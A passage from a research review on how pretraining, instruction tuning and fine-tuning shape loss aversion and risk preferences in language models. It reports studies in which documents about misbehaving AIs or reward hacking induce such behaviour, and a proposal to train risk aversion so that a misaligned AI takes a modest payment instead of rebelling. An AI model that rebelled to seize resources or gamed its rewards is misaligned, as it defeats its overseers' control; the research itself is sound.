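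GPT-4o's λ was only 1.09 without a paper in the prompt, which is also evidence against a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its training data very probably included many papers and textbooks reporting that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. If training on them had the same effect as putting them in a prompt, λ should have been well above 1.09. This evidence is not conclusive, because post-training may have hidden a tendency that GPT-4o learned earlier.

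### Descriptions that do change behaviour

Training on descriptions can still influence behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin spoke German. When they prompted the model to act as Pangolin, it answered in German.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale by pretraining models with extra documents about how AI systems behave, which made up about 1% of the training data. The model without them chose the harmful action in 45% of test scenarios. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised this to 51%, while documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. On questions about situations the documents did not cover, only the documents about good behaviour made a difference.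 In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour could shift after it trained on documents that discussed that behaviour without demonstrating it.

These documents described AI systems, whereas papers on loss aversion describe people, which may matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained models on documents in favour of animal welfare. The documents had a larger effect when they linked compassion for animals to being an AI assistant. In a separate experiment, a model trained on such documents scored 76.8% on a test of concern for animals, but about 52% after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

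Models can also acquire preferences from text about people. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the model Kimi K2.6 on 4,000 short stories about people helping others. In some versions, the helper's body language, but never their words, suggested that they liked or disliked working on spreadsheets. Kimi then chose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It picked the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories in which the helpers seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories in which the helpers seemed to dislike them.

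Training on stories about loss-averse people might therefore make an assistant more loss averse. But the assistant in these experiments copied characters more when they resembled it. In one comparison, it showed a habit in about 30% of conversations when the characters with that habit gave help, and in about 20% when they asked for help. A research report usually describes its participants with averages and percentages, which gives a model even less of a character to imitate.

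The tone of research papers may also limit their influence on models. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) fine-tuned two small models on sets of 100 short passages about animals. Both models supported animal welfare less after training on hedged wording than on direct wording, and more after training on explicit moral language than on neutral description. If this also applies to attitudes to money, a cautious report that people tend to avoid losses should have less effect than an article urging readers never to risk their savings.

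### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on text about human loss aversion and then measured the model's own λ. Two projects come close. *Be.FM* (2025) describes a family of models trained on a mixture of surveys, experimental data and research literature to predict human behaviour, but does not isolate the effect of the literature. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models on 10.7 million human choices from 160 experiments, but they measured how well the models predicted people's choices, not what the models themselves would choose.

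A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one on reports that people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, and the other on the same reports with the figures changed to show equal weighting. Both would then choose between new gambles, with no mention of human behaviour in the prompt.

Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1931, allows a rougher comparison. Its training text predates prospect theory by almost half a century. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that Talkie's developers also released a model with the same design and training budget, trained on modern web text. If published research makes models loss averse, the modern version should have the higher λ. But the two sets of text differ in many other ways, including how people write about money, so a higher λ would not show that research papers were the cause.

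## Comparing models at different stages of training

Developers often release versions of a language model from more than one stage of training, so researchers can look for the stage at which a bias appears or disappears. A bias in a base model must have come from pretraining. If a bias appears only after instruction tuning or RLHF, that training may have created it, or may have brought out a tendency that the base model had but did not express. Comparisons so far have covered dozens of biases, but few have tested for loss aversion, and none has given a usable estimate of its coefficient, λ, at successive stages.

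### Three biases before and after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with tuned versions on three biases, none of which involves losses.

The decoy effect occurs when adding an irrelevant option changes how people choose between the original ones. Suppose someone is choosing between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone rated 60. A third phone, at $400 and rated 50, costs more than the second and is lower in quality, so nobody has reason to buy it. Yet adding it makes people more likely to choose the second phone.

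The certainty effect is a preference for outcomes that are sure to happen. Offered a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to choose the 20% chance of $4,000. Offered an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000, they tend to choose the certain $3,000, although the $4,000 option has the higher expected value both times. Prospect theory attributes the switch to the way people distort probabilities. At Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, an 80% chance has a weight of about 61%, while a certain outcome has a weight of 100%.

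Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The premises "all diamonds are gems" and "some gems are transparent" do not imply that some diamonds are transparent. People often accept the argument anyway because the conclusion is true. They spot the flaw more easily when the argument uses made-up words.

For the first two biases, the score is the share of the time a model picked the target option with the trigger present, minus the share without it. A model that chose the second phone 90% of the time with the decoy and 70% without it would score 0.20. For belief bias, the score is how much more often a model answered correctly when believability pointed to the right answer than when the words were made up. The table gives each base model's score, followed by the score of a tuned version. DaVinci is the original GPT-3.

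| Bias | DaVinci → DaVinci-003 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy favouring the dearer product | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper product | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
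| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

Certainty and belief scores rose in all three families, although the rise in T5's certainty score was not statistically significant. The decoy results were mixed. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product nearly every time even without a decoy, which left little room for an increase. DaVinci-002, an intermediate OpenAI model, had a certainty score of 0.24, compared with 0.67 for DaVinci-003, whose training added RLHF. Itzhak and colleagues interpret this as evidence that RLHF can strengthen biases further, but OpenAI did not publish everything that changed between the two models.

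A base model can score near zero without choosing rationally. In the decoy questions, DaVinci picked the last option almost every time. Because the researchers varied the order, always picking the last option would select the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, for a score of −0.17. DaVinci's two scores were −0.15 and −0.17. It seems to have ignored the products, and if so, it could not have shown a human-like bias about them.

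Base models may also need help to recognise that they should answer a question. Itzhak and colleagues put a few unrelated choices in the prompt, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, to show the format. Base Mistral's certainty score then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as Mistral-Instruct's score without examples, so instruction tuning may only have made an existing bias visible in Mistral. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples.

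### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separates the effects of the two stages by finetuning each of two base models on the instruction data that developers had used for the other. After the swap, each base model should show the same biases as before if they come from pretraining, and the other model's biases if they come from the instruction data.

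The two models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published the instruction data. Instruction tuning had already changed belief bias on valid arguments from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5 but from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo, so it does not always push a bias in the human direction.

The researchers trained each base model on its usual instruction data three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the examples and some starting values. They also trained three copies of each on the other model's data. OLMo's usual data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's usual data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks, each with a single instruction and answer.

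They tested the resulting models for 32 biases. For 30 of these, they used a set of workplace decisions with 1,000 test cases per bias. Each case had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias. The score, from −1 to 1, reflected the difference between the model's answers to the two versions.

Some scores varied considerably with the random seed used in training. The three copies of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Averaging over seeds helped, but across all the biases the averages correlated only moderately with the scores of the developers' tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

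Each model now had a list of 32 scores, and the researchers measured how far apart these lists were. They grouped the models by base model, then by instruction data, and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. The silhouette score compares a model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means tight, widely separated groups, and 0 means no separation.

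Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Only the first was statistically significant. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups, with no information about their training, also reached 0.104. When the researchers used separate scores for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias, the gap narrowed to 0.066 for base model and 0.034 for instruction data, and both were significant.

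Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. Their result supports a larger role for the base model, but even a separation of 0.104 is weak. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases, so models that shared a base still differed a great deal.

The experiment also never varied pretraining by itself. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining text, and any of these could have made their biases differ. To isolate pretraining, the researchers would have had to train the same architecture on two collections of text and then train both versions on identical instruction data, which they considered too expensive.

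They also saved computing power by adjusting a limited set of added parameters instead of the whole network, which may have preserved more of the base model's behaviour. Six models based on Llama 2 and Mistral, which other groups had tuned in full, showed the same pattern. The experiment covered four base models in all and did not test RLHF.

### Loss aversion in the swap experiment

Loss aversion appears to be an exception to the overall pattern across the 32 biases. The table shows average scores for two of the biases, along with the scores of the developers' own versions of the models.

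| Model | Framing effect | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, trained on Tulu-2 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| OLMo, trained on Flan | 0.47 | −0.09 |
| T5, trained on Tulu-2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| T5, trained on Flan | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Developers' OLMo (Tulu-2) | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| Developers' T5 (Flan) | 0.44 | −0.04 |

In the first four rows, the framing effect depends on the base model, but loss aversion depends on the instruction data. All six copies trained on Tulu-2 had higher loss-aversion scores than any of the six trained on Flan. Tulu-2's conversations may contain more advice about decisions than Flan's short tasks, but the experiment did not test which examples mattered.

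The last two rows make both patterns less convincing. The developers' version of OLMo learned from Tulu-2 and showed no loss aversion, and their version of T5 had a framing score close to OLMo's. One or two neat patterns could also appear by chance among 32 biases.

These scores only compare answers to two versions of a question, so they are not estimates of λ. On a seven-point scale, answering 4 to the neutral version and 5 to the other gives a score of 0.2, which is about the size of Tulu-2's loss-aversion scores.

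### Predicting people's answers

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) examines how well models predict human decisions before and after post-training. It introduces Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts from psychology experiments covering 208,021 people and about 25.9 million responses. A model reads the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, then assigns probabilities to the possible next answers.

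Binz and colleagues penalised a model according to the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so a confident wrong prediction receives a large penalty. Suppose 70% of people pick option A. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average penalty of about 0.61, while one that gives it 99% averages about 1.39, although both give A the higher probability.

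In the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison. The average effect size (the difference in penalties relative to their spread) was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small, since the usual rule of thumb counts even 0.2 as small. But the decline appeared in every domain, including choices between gambles, and was largest in reasoning and language tasks.

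The effect of instruction tuning has also grown across four generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even as the base models became better at predicting people. The answer to which post-trained models assigned the highest probability also matched the human answer less often, so overconfidence does not fully explain the effect.

Post-training can make a model more human-like when its purpose is to imitate people. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that researchers fine-tuned on human choices, predicted human behaviour better than its base model in experiments it was not trained on, with an effect size of 0.28. Binz and colleagues suggest that ordinary post-training instead replaces human heuristics with answers that are correct by some standard.

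Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a similar decline in some tasks but not in others. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models by how closely each model's probabilities correlated with 10,050 decisions that people made while bargaining, negotiating, deciding whether to trust a seller, or playing simple games over several rounds. After they excluded unreliable comparisons, the base model correlated more closely in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22.

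Base models also won about five times as often as post-trained models when both received plain text and when both received the post-trained model's chat format, so the prompt format did not cause the difference. Post-trained models did better in the first round of bargaining, winning 61 comparisons to 32, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Once players have a history, they retaliate, return favours and form opinions of each other, and base models seem to predict this better.

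The advantage reversed when there was no history. Post-trained models predicted people's choices better in games played only once, winning 57 comparisons to 14, and on 1,001 choices between lotteries, winning 62 to 28. In the one-off games, their predictions were closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and people's choices also tended to follow it. For the lotteries, Shapira and colleagues suggest that understanding the problem and following instructions helps.

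The lottery result seems to contradict Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training made predictions worse for gambles too. But their transcripts usually include the participant's earlier choices, while each lottery was presented on its own. The measures also differ. If 60%, 70% and 80% of people accept three lotteries, a model that gives acceptance probabilities of 97%, 98% and 99% correlates perfectly with them but would score very badly on Binz and colleagues' measure.

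Both studies used open models, because companies rarely release base versions of their most capable systems, and neither estimated the models' own λ.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested how 20 models and 360 people chose from each of three pairs of options. Each pair had one version with gains and another with losses of the same size.

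| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

The models fell into two groups. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with the choices that maximise expected value. For conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5, but this did not make them human-like. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched people most closely, and its choices had a correlation of only 0.42 with theirs. People's choices had a correlation of 0.14 with those that maximise expected value, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it.

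Ge and colleagues found that conversational models often changed their choices when the order of the options changed or when gains became losses, while reasoning models rarely did. People were also less sensitive to the switch from gains to losses than the conversational models, which is surprising given how well known human framing effects are.

The way they measured sensitivity helps explain this. A framing effect usually involves two descriptions of the same outcomes, but their loss version is a mirror image of the gain version, with different outcomes. They counted a chooser as consistent for picking one option for gains and the other for losses. Someone who maximises expected value does this, because the option that wins more on average also loses more on average. Someone who takes a certain gain of 3,500 but gambles to avoid a certain loss of 3,500 also does this, and that is the pattern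 prospect theory describes. People's high consistency is therefore compatible with the usual human bias.

Choosers count as inconsistent if they pick the same option both times. A model would do this if it always took the certain amount, or if it always chose whichever option came first. The conversational models' choices did depend heavily on order, so some of their apparent sensitivity to losses may reflect a preference for one position in the list.

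### What mathematical training changes

Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is probably the main reason the two groups differ. Among related open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version trained for mathematics, behaved like the reasoning models. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-30B differed in the same way, as did those of Olmo 3 7B.

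For Olmo 3, the researchers could also test models saved after each stage of post-training. The first stage uses example answers, the second (preference training) uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the third uses reinforcement learning. The reasoning and conversational versions already differed after the first stage, and the later stages had no systematic effect. This is some evidence that preference training did not cause the difference between the versions, at least in this family of models.

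Olmo's developers made the conversational version by taking the reasoning version after its first stage of training and training it further on conversational examples. On a consistency scale capped at 1,000, the reasoning version scored 1,000 for gains, while the conversational version scored 309 after its own first stage. Training a model to converse can apparently weaken, or at least hide, what it learned from reasoning examples.

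Reasoning models can also calculate expected values before they answer, so their choices may reflect better arithmetic more than different preferences. Asking conversational models to calculate did not have the same effect. Asking them for a one-sentence explanation usually moved their choices closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less.

None of the 20 models was a base model, so the experiment cannot show whether the conversational models' habits began in pretraining. It also cannot be used to estimate λ, because no gamble mixed a possible gain with a possible loss. Estimates of other tendencies depended on the version of prospect theory used. For the same human choices, the exponent of the value curve was 0.87 under one version and 0.04 under another. Adding mixed gambles to tests of the saved Olmo models would be a simple way to find out whether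 λ changes between training stages.

### Stated odds and past results

People tend to give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn from experience, a difference psychologists call the description–experience gap. Ge and colleagues tested a version of this in models by replacing the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Their models read this list instead of choosing repeatedly and seeing the results, as the models in Horowitz and Plonsky's experiment did.

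The lists moved every leading model's choices away from expected value. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models, whose choices also became more like people's. Among open models, even reasoning models often changed a lot, although the larger ones stayed closer to expected value than the smaller ones. People, by contrast, came closer to expected value when they saw lists.

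Short lists of results can mislead even a chooser who calculates perfectly. In 20 draws, a 10% chance of 7 pays out twice on average, totaling 14, and a 20% chance of 4 pays out four times, totaling 16. One extra 7 makes the worse gamble look better. This may partly explain why many models came closer to expected value with 100 results than with 20. Lack of space is probably not the explanation, because the lists would easily have fit within the models' prompt length limits.

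The gap matters for claims about where biases come from. A reasoning model that follows expected value when it reads the odds may still have biases in other settings. It may have learned a procedure that works well when a problem states the odds but less well when the model has to work them out.

### Inaction and the word "no"

Some evidence links chatbot training to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing. This bias could easily be mistaken for loss aversion. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question.

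404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer no when asked whether to leave the call and help, then contradict itself by also answering no when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help.

In a final study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, but the pretrained version and Centaur did not. Centaur had also been fine-tuned, so the biases probably came from chatbot training in particular. However, the comparison covers only one family of models and does not show which part of that training was responsible.

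Yes-or-no questions also make it hard to tell what a model is biased towards. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a model could favour "no" because it disapproves of the action, because it favours the word itself, or because of where the word appears among the printed answers.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. One question asks whether to have the friend do it. The other says the friend will do it unless stopped, and asks whether to stop them. A model that answers no to both favours inaction regardless of whether the deer is put down.

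Larger models did this less often. The rate fell from 49% in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 11% in the 70-billion-parameter version, and from 55% in a smaller version of Gemma 3 to 30% in a larger one. These rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on the selected dilemmas and 12% on a sample of those they left out. Choosing inaction always meant answering "no", so the test cannot distinguish a preference for doing nothing from a preference for the word "no".

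The same problem can affect gambles. When a researcher asks a model whether it accepts a coin flip that wins $6 or loses $5, refusing means both doing nothing and answering no. A chatbot that favours inaction or answering no could look loss averse while giving losses no extra weight. Tak and colleagues' separate term for general reluctance would absorb some of this effect. Researchers could also tell the model that the bet will go ahead unless it objects, and ask whether it objects. A model that refused the ordinary bet because of the possible loss should now answer yes.

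### How a model can become more biased and less human-like

Instruction tuning raised several bias scores, but post-training generally made models worse at predicting people's answers. Both findings can be true because bias scores, fit to human answers and closeness to expected value measure different things.

In this invented example, 40% of people choose the $3,000 option when it has a 25% chance of paying, and 80% choose it when it is certain. The table compares these people with three imaginary models, using the same penalty as Binz and colleagues. A lower penalty means a better fit to people.

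| Chooser | Picks $3,000 at 25% | Picks $3,000 when certain | Certainty score | Average penalty | Choices with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.59 | 40% |
| Model that chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Model with an exaggerated bias | 1% | 99% | 0.98 | 1.39 | 50% |
| Model that follows expected value | 1% | 1% | 0 | 2.77 | 99% |

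The random model has no bias, but it predicts people better than the model with the exaggerated bias, which switches in the human direction far more reliably than people do. If training turned the random model into the exaggerated one, its bias score would rise and its fit to people would get worse. If training turned it into the third model instead, its fit would also get worse, but its bias score would stay at zero.

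Real models show signs of both changes. DaVinci-003 has a certainty score of 0.67, compared with zero for the base model, which resembles a move towards exaggerated bias. The reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested are close to the last row. Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes preferences more human-like. They could therefore be right about the direction of some biases, even if RLHF makes models worse at predicting how often people choose each option.

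A lower bias score does not guarantee better decisions. The random model scores zero, but it misses the option with the higher expected value half the time. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* notes that people's biases and heuristics often serve them well, and suggests judging each one by how it performs in practice before trying to remove it from a model.

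## Fine-tuning that changes attitudes to risk

Fine-tuning experiments test the same model before and after training on known examples, so they show more directly than comparisons of released models how easily training can change choices between gambles. Training on a thousand worked answers can make a small model strongly risk averse. In another experiment, training on fewer than 200 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers made a model much more cautious with money, though nobody intended this. There is much less evidence that fine-tuning can produce loss aversion.

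### Why some researchers want risk-averse models

In 2026 Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill proposed training AI systems to be risk averse about resources such as money and computing power. They were concerned about misaligned systems, which have goals their developers did not intend. Such a system might have to choose between cooperating with people for a modest payment and rebelling, which could fail but might win it enormous resources. If it were risk neutral, people would have to offer it as much as it could expect to win by rebelling, which they could not afford. A sufficiently risk-averse system would take the modest payment.

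Thornley and MacAskill recommend a specific form called constant absolute risk aversion. Later experiments used the version

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is an amount in dollars and u is how much the agent values it. More money always helps, but the benefit levels off quickly. An agent with these preferences would rather have $70 for certain than an even chance of any sum, however large, or nothing. A sure $231 would beat even a 90% chance.

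The agent is risk-averse but not loss-averse. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes its choice, so it fails Tversky and Kahneman's check for loss aversion. It accepts the coin flip that wins $6 or loses $5, which it values at about 35 cents. But it accepts a flip that could lose $50 only if the prize is at least about $105, and it rejects any flip that could lose $70, however large the prize. An experimenter who offered it only the $50 bet would infer a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of about 2.1.

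### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Developers could not safely or cheaply train a system on real gambles over vast resources, so caution learned from small gambles would have to carry over to large ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on Qwen3-8B. The training questions had prizes of up to $100. The test questions went up to $10 million and then to sums 98 orders of magnitude beyond the training range. For the largest sums, the researchers prompted the model to treat the figures as correspondingly large quantities of resources.

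They tried several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers. Tie training replaces some of the questions with ones where two or three options are equally good. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a better answer more likely relative to a worse one. Activation steering, which Tak and colleagues used to induce fear, adds a pattern to the network's internal activity. The table shows how often the model chose the safer "cooperate" option at astronomical stakes. The training set sizes come from *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which reused the methods.

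| Method | Training examples | Chose to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 worked answers | 70% |
| Tie training | 1,000, including 300 ties | 70% |
| DPO | 600 pairs of answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | Not stated | 39% |

The effects also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen3 models and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. The workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* also reports that the learned caution partly carried over to gambles over GPU-hours, lives saved and money for a user, and that training did not significantly reduce general ability. It reports mixed results from activation steering.

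Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. It rated risk-averse reasoning above risk-neutral or excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. Recognising the intended answer was much easier than reliably choosing it, since even the model that chose best took the "rebel" option about a third of the time at astronomical stakes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet a dependable safeguard.

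A model may be able to generalise across 98 orders of magnitude without having learned how strongly to weigh amounts. In one of the medium-stakes questions, the safe option has an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000. The other has a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000. For an agent with the target preferences, a $70,000 loss is so bad that only its probability matters. A model could therefore answer correctly by always picking the option less likely to lose, a rule that works equally well at any scale.

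On the same question, this training also differs greatly from human loss aversion. With undistorted probabilities and linear value for gains and for losses, a chooser would need a λ of about 120 to prefer the safe option. With Tversky and Kahneman's median λ of 2.25, the same chooser would take the risky one.

### Describing a character instead of giving answers

Dhoot and colleagues tested whether a description of a character could be used to make models risk averse. They wrote short first-person statements, for example that the model values money less and less as it gains more, along with the formula for the target preferences. A copy of the model with these statements in its prompt acted as a teacher. The model being trained wrote answers to 960 open-ended situations, and the training moved it towards the answers the teacher would have given. The main test used choices between two options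 with stated probabilities, and none of the training situations had that format.

They trained two newer Qwen models and two Gemma 4 models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, and compared them with models trained by Zhang and colleagues' methods. The new tests hid the decision inside a larger task, required the model to act through a software tool, replaced numerical odds with words, or removed the list of options. On the two Qwen models, the best of twelve versions trained on a character chose as intended in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on worked answers or pairs. The average advantage was probably smaller. On the Gemma models, the older methods did as well as character training or better.

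When a question didn't list options, models trained by the older methods often answered in their training format and staked the whole budget on the gamble. They had apparently learned part of their caution only as a way of answering questions that list options. After training on a character, the largest Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the intended degree of risk aversion.

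The training also made all four models more inclined to choose smaller immediate rewards over larger later ones, although it had not targeted this preference. A preference for modest, reliable payments may have generalised into impatience, but the experiment did not test this explanation. Changes in power-seeking and the desire for wealth were small or inconsistent.

### Training towards human preferences

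Other researchers have fine-tuned models to resemble people with particular attitudes to risk. In *Comparing Risk Preferences and Reference Dependence in Humans and AI*, the Kyoto University economists Iwamoto, Ishihara and Ida (2025) combine fine-tuning with personas, which are descriptions of people for a model to imitate. Reference dependence means judging outcomes relative to a reference point.

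In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) used 400 personas generated by a language model. They had models label each persona as risk loving, risk neutral or risk averse, then used DPO to favour statements that matched the persona's label over statements that didn't. For a risk-loving persona, the preferred statement might describe the thrill of gambling. The training data included no choices by real people, and the labels partly reflected stereotypes. Llama 3 8B labelled 94.5% of the female personas risk averse, but only 24.5% of the male ones.

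The test used new personas and had the models compare gambles with sure amounts, so the trained attitude had to carry over from statements to choices. The table shows the results for personas who sought risk with both gains and losses, and for those who avoided it with both. The last column gives the weight of a $100 loss relative to a $100 gain, calculated from λ and the fitted exponents.

| Model and persona | λ before and after | Weight of a $100 loss before and after |
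|---|---|---|
| Llama, seeks risk | 0.42 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.18 |
| Llama, avoids risk | 0.32 → 0.55 | 0.28 → 0.37 |
| OLMo 2 7B, seeks risk | 1.03 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.98 |
| OLMo 2 7B, avoids risk | 1.03 → 1.09 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

Fine-tuning moved the loss-aversion parameter, λ, in the intended direction in every case and barely changed the exponent for gains. But in OLMo, the exponent for losses also changed, which almost cancelled the effect of the new λ for a $100 loss. Llama's choices did shift, though it gave losses much less weight than gains even when imitating a cautious person. In the published version of the study, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude only that DPO can improve the loss-related parameters.

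The fitting method is another reason for doubt. The printed formula compares a gamble's subjective value with a sure amount in dollars, without applying the value function to the sure amount. λ should cancel when every outcome is a loss, but in this formula it does not. If Liu and colleagues fitted the formula as printed, their λ partly reflects how the model values losses in general and is a poor measure of loss aversion.

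### Caution as a side effect of safety training

One of these experiments comes closest to spontaneous emergence because its training had a purpose other than changing attitudes to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned the small model Mistral 7B to be harmless, helpful and honest. A typical example taught it to decline a request for bomb-making instructions. After the training, 98% of its answers described it as risk averse, whereas most had been risk neutral before.

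*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), the expanded version, covers 50 models instead of 30 and repeats the fine-tuning with 178 examples. The fine-tuning started from the instruction-tuned version of Mistral rather than a base model in the usual sense. The table shows the model's average answers to four tasks before and after training on all three qualities.

| Task | Scale | Before | After |
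|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount staked on a gamble | $0 to $10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Choice among six gambles, safest first | 1 to 6 | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Investment in shares instead of bonds | 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

The gamble in the second row has a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much, so each dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average. Someone with a λ above about 1.23 would stake nothing, but so might someone who disliked risk without being loss averse. The six gambles are more informative because none of them can lose money. The safest pays $28 for certain and the riskiest pays either $2 or $70. The shift towards the safer gambles therefore looks like risk aversion, unless the model treated the sure $28 as its reference point.

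Ouyang and colleagues report that the fully trained model stayed cautious even when they told it to be risk loving. It staked nothing on the gamble, while the original model staked $8.16 on average. But the fully trained model also staked nothing when told to be risk neutral or risk averse, which could mean that it had stopped responding properly to the task. The caution of the version trained only to be harmless was easy to override. That version staked $9.00 when told to be risk loving and $0.10 when told to be risk averse.

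Other results suggest that the full training changed more than risk preference. Mistral's score on a sentiment-recognition test fell from 70% to 17%. When it read companies' earnings calls and judged whether they planned to invest more, its average score fell from 0.124 to 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution. However, they gave a zero both to predictions of no change and to responses that the text contained no relevant information, so a model that stopped finding the information would get the same result.

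The study compared the fine-tuned model with the original, not with a copy trained on an equal number of neutral answers, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning a small model on a narrow set of examples, whatever their content. The word "risk" in the training data is a less likely cause, because training on helpfulness or honesty examples, which did not contain the word, also increased caution.

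### Whether the side effect holds in newer models

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama and Qwen. Across all five models, they estimate that a 10% rise in scores for ethical answers reduced risk taking by 2% to 8%, depending on the task. Mistral improved most on the ethical questions and had one of the largest falls in risk taking. GPT-4o, which answered more than 90% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning, changed little on either measure. Running each task 500 times per model does not make up for the small sample of five models.

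A looser comparison across released models gave a weak result in the same direction. Models with better safety rankings tended to take fewer risks, but the rankings explained only about 9% of the variation in stated willingness to take risks. Developers' choices about data and design could easily account for such a small link. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) supports the narrower point that post-training can change risk preferences, and found that it did so more stably than the other methods tested.

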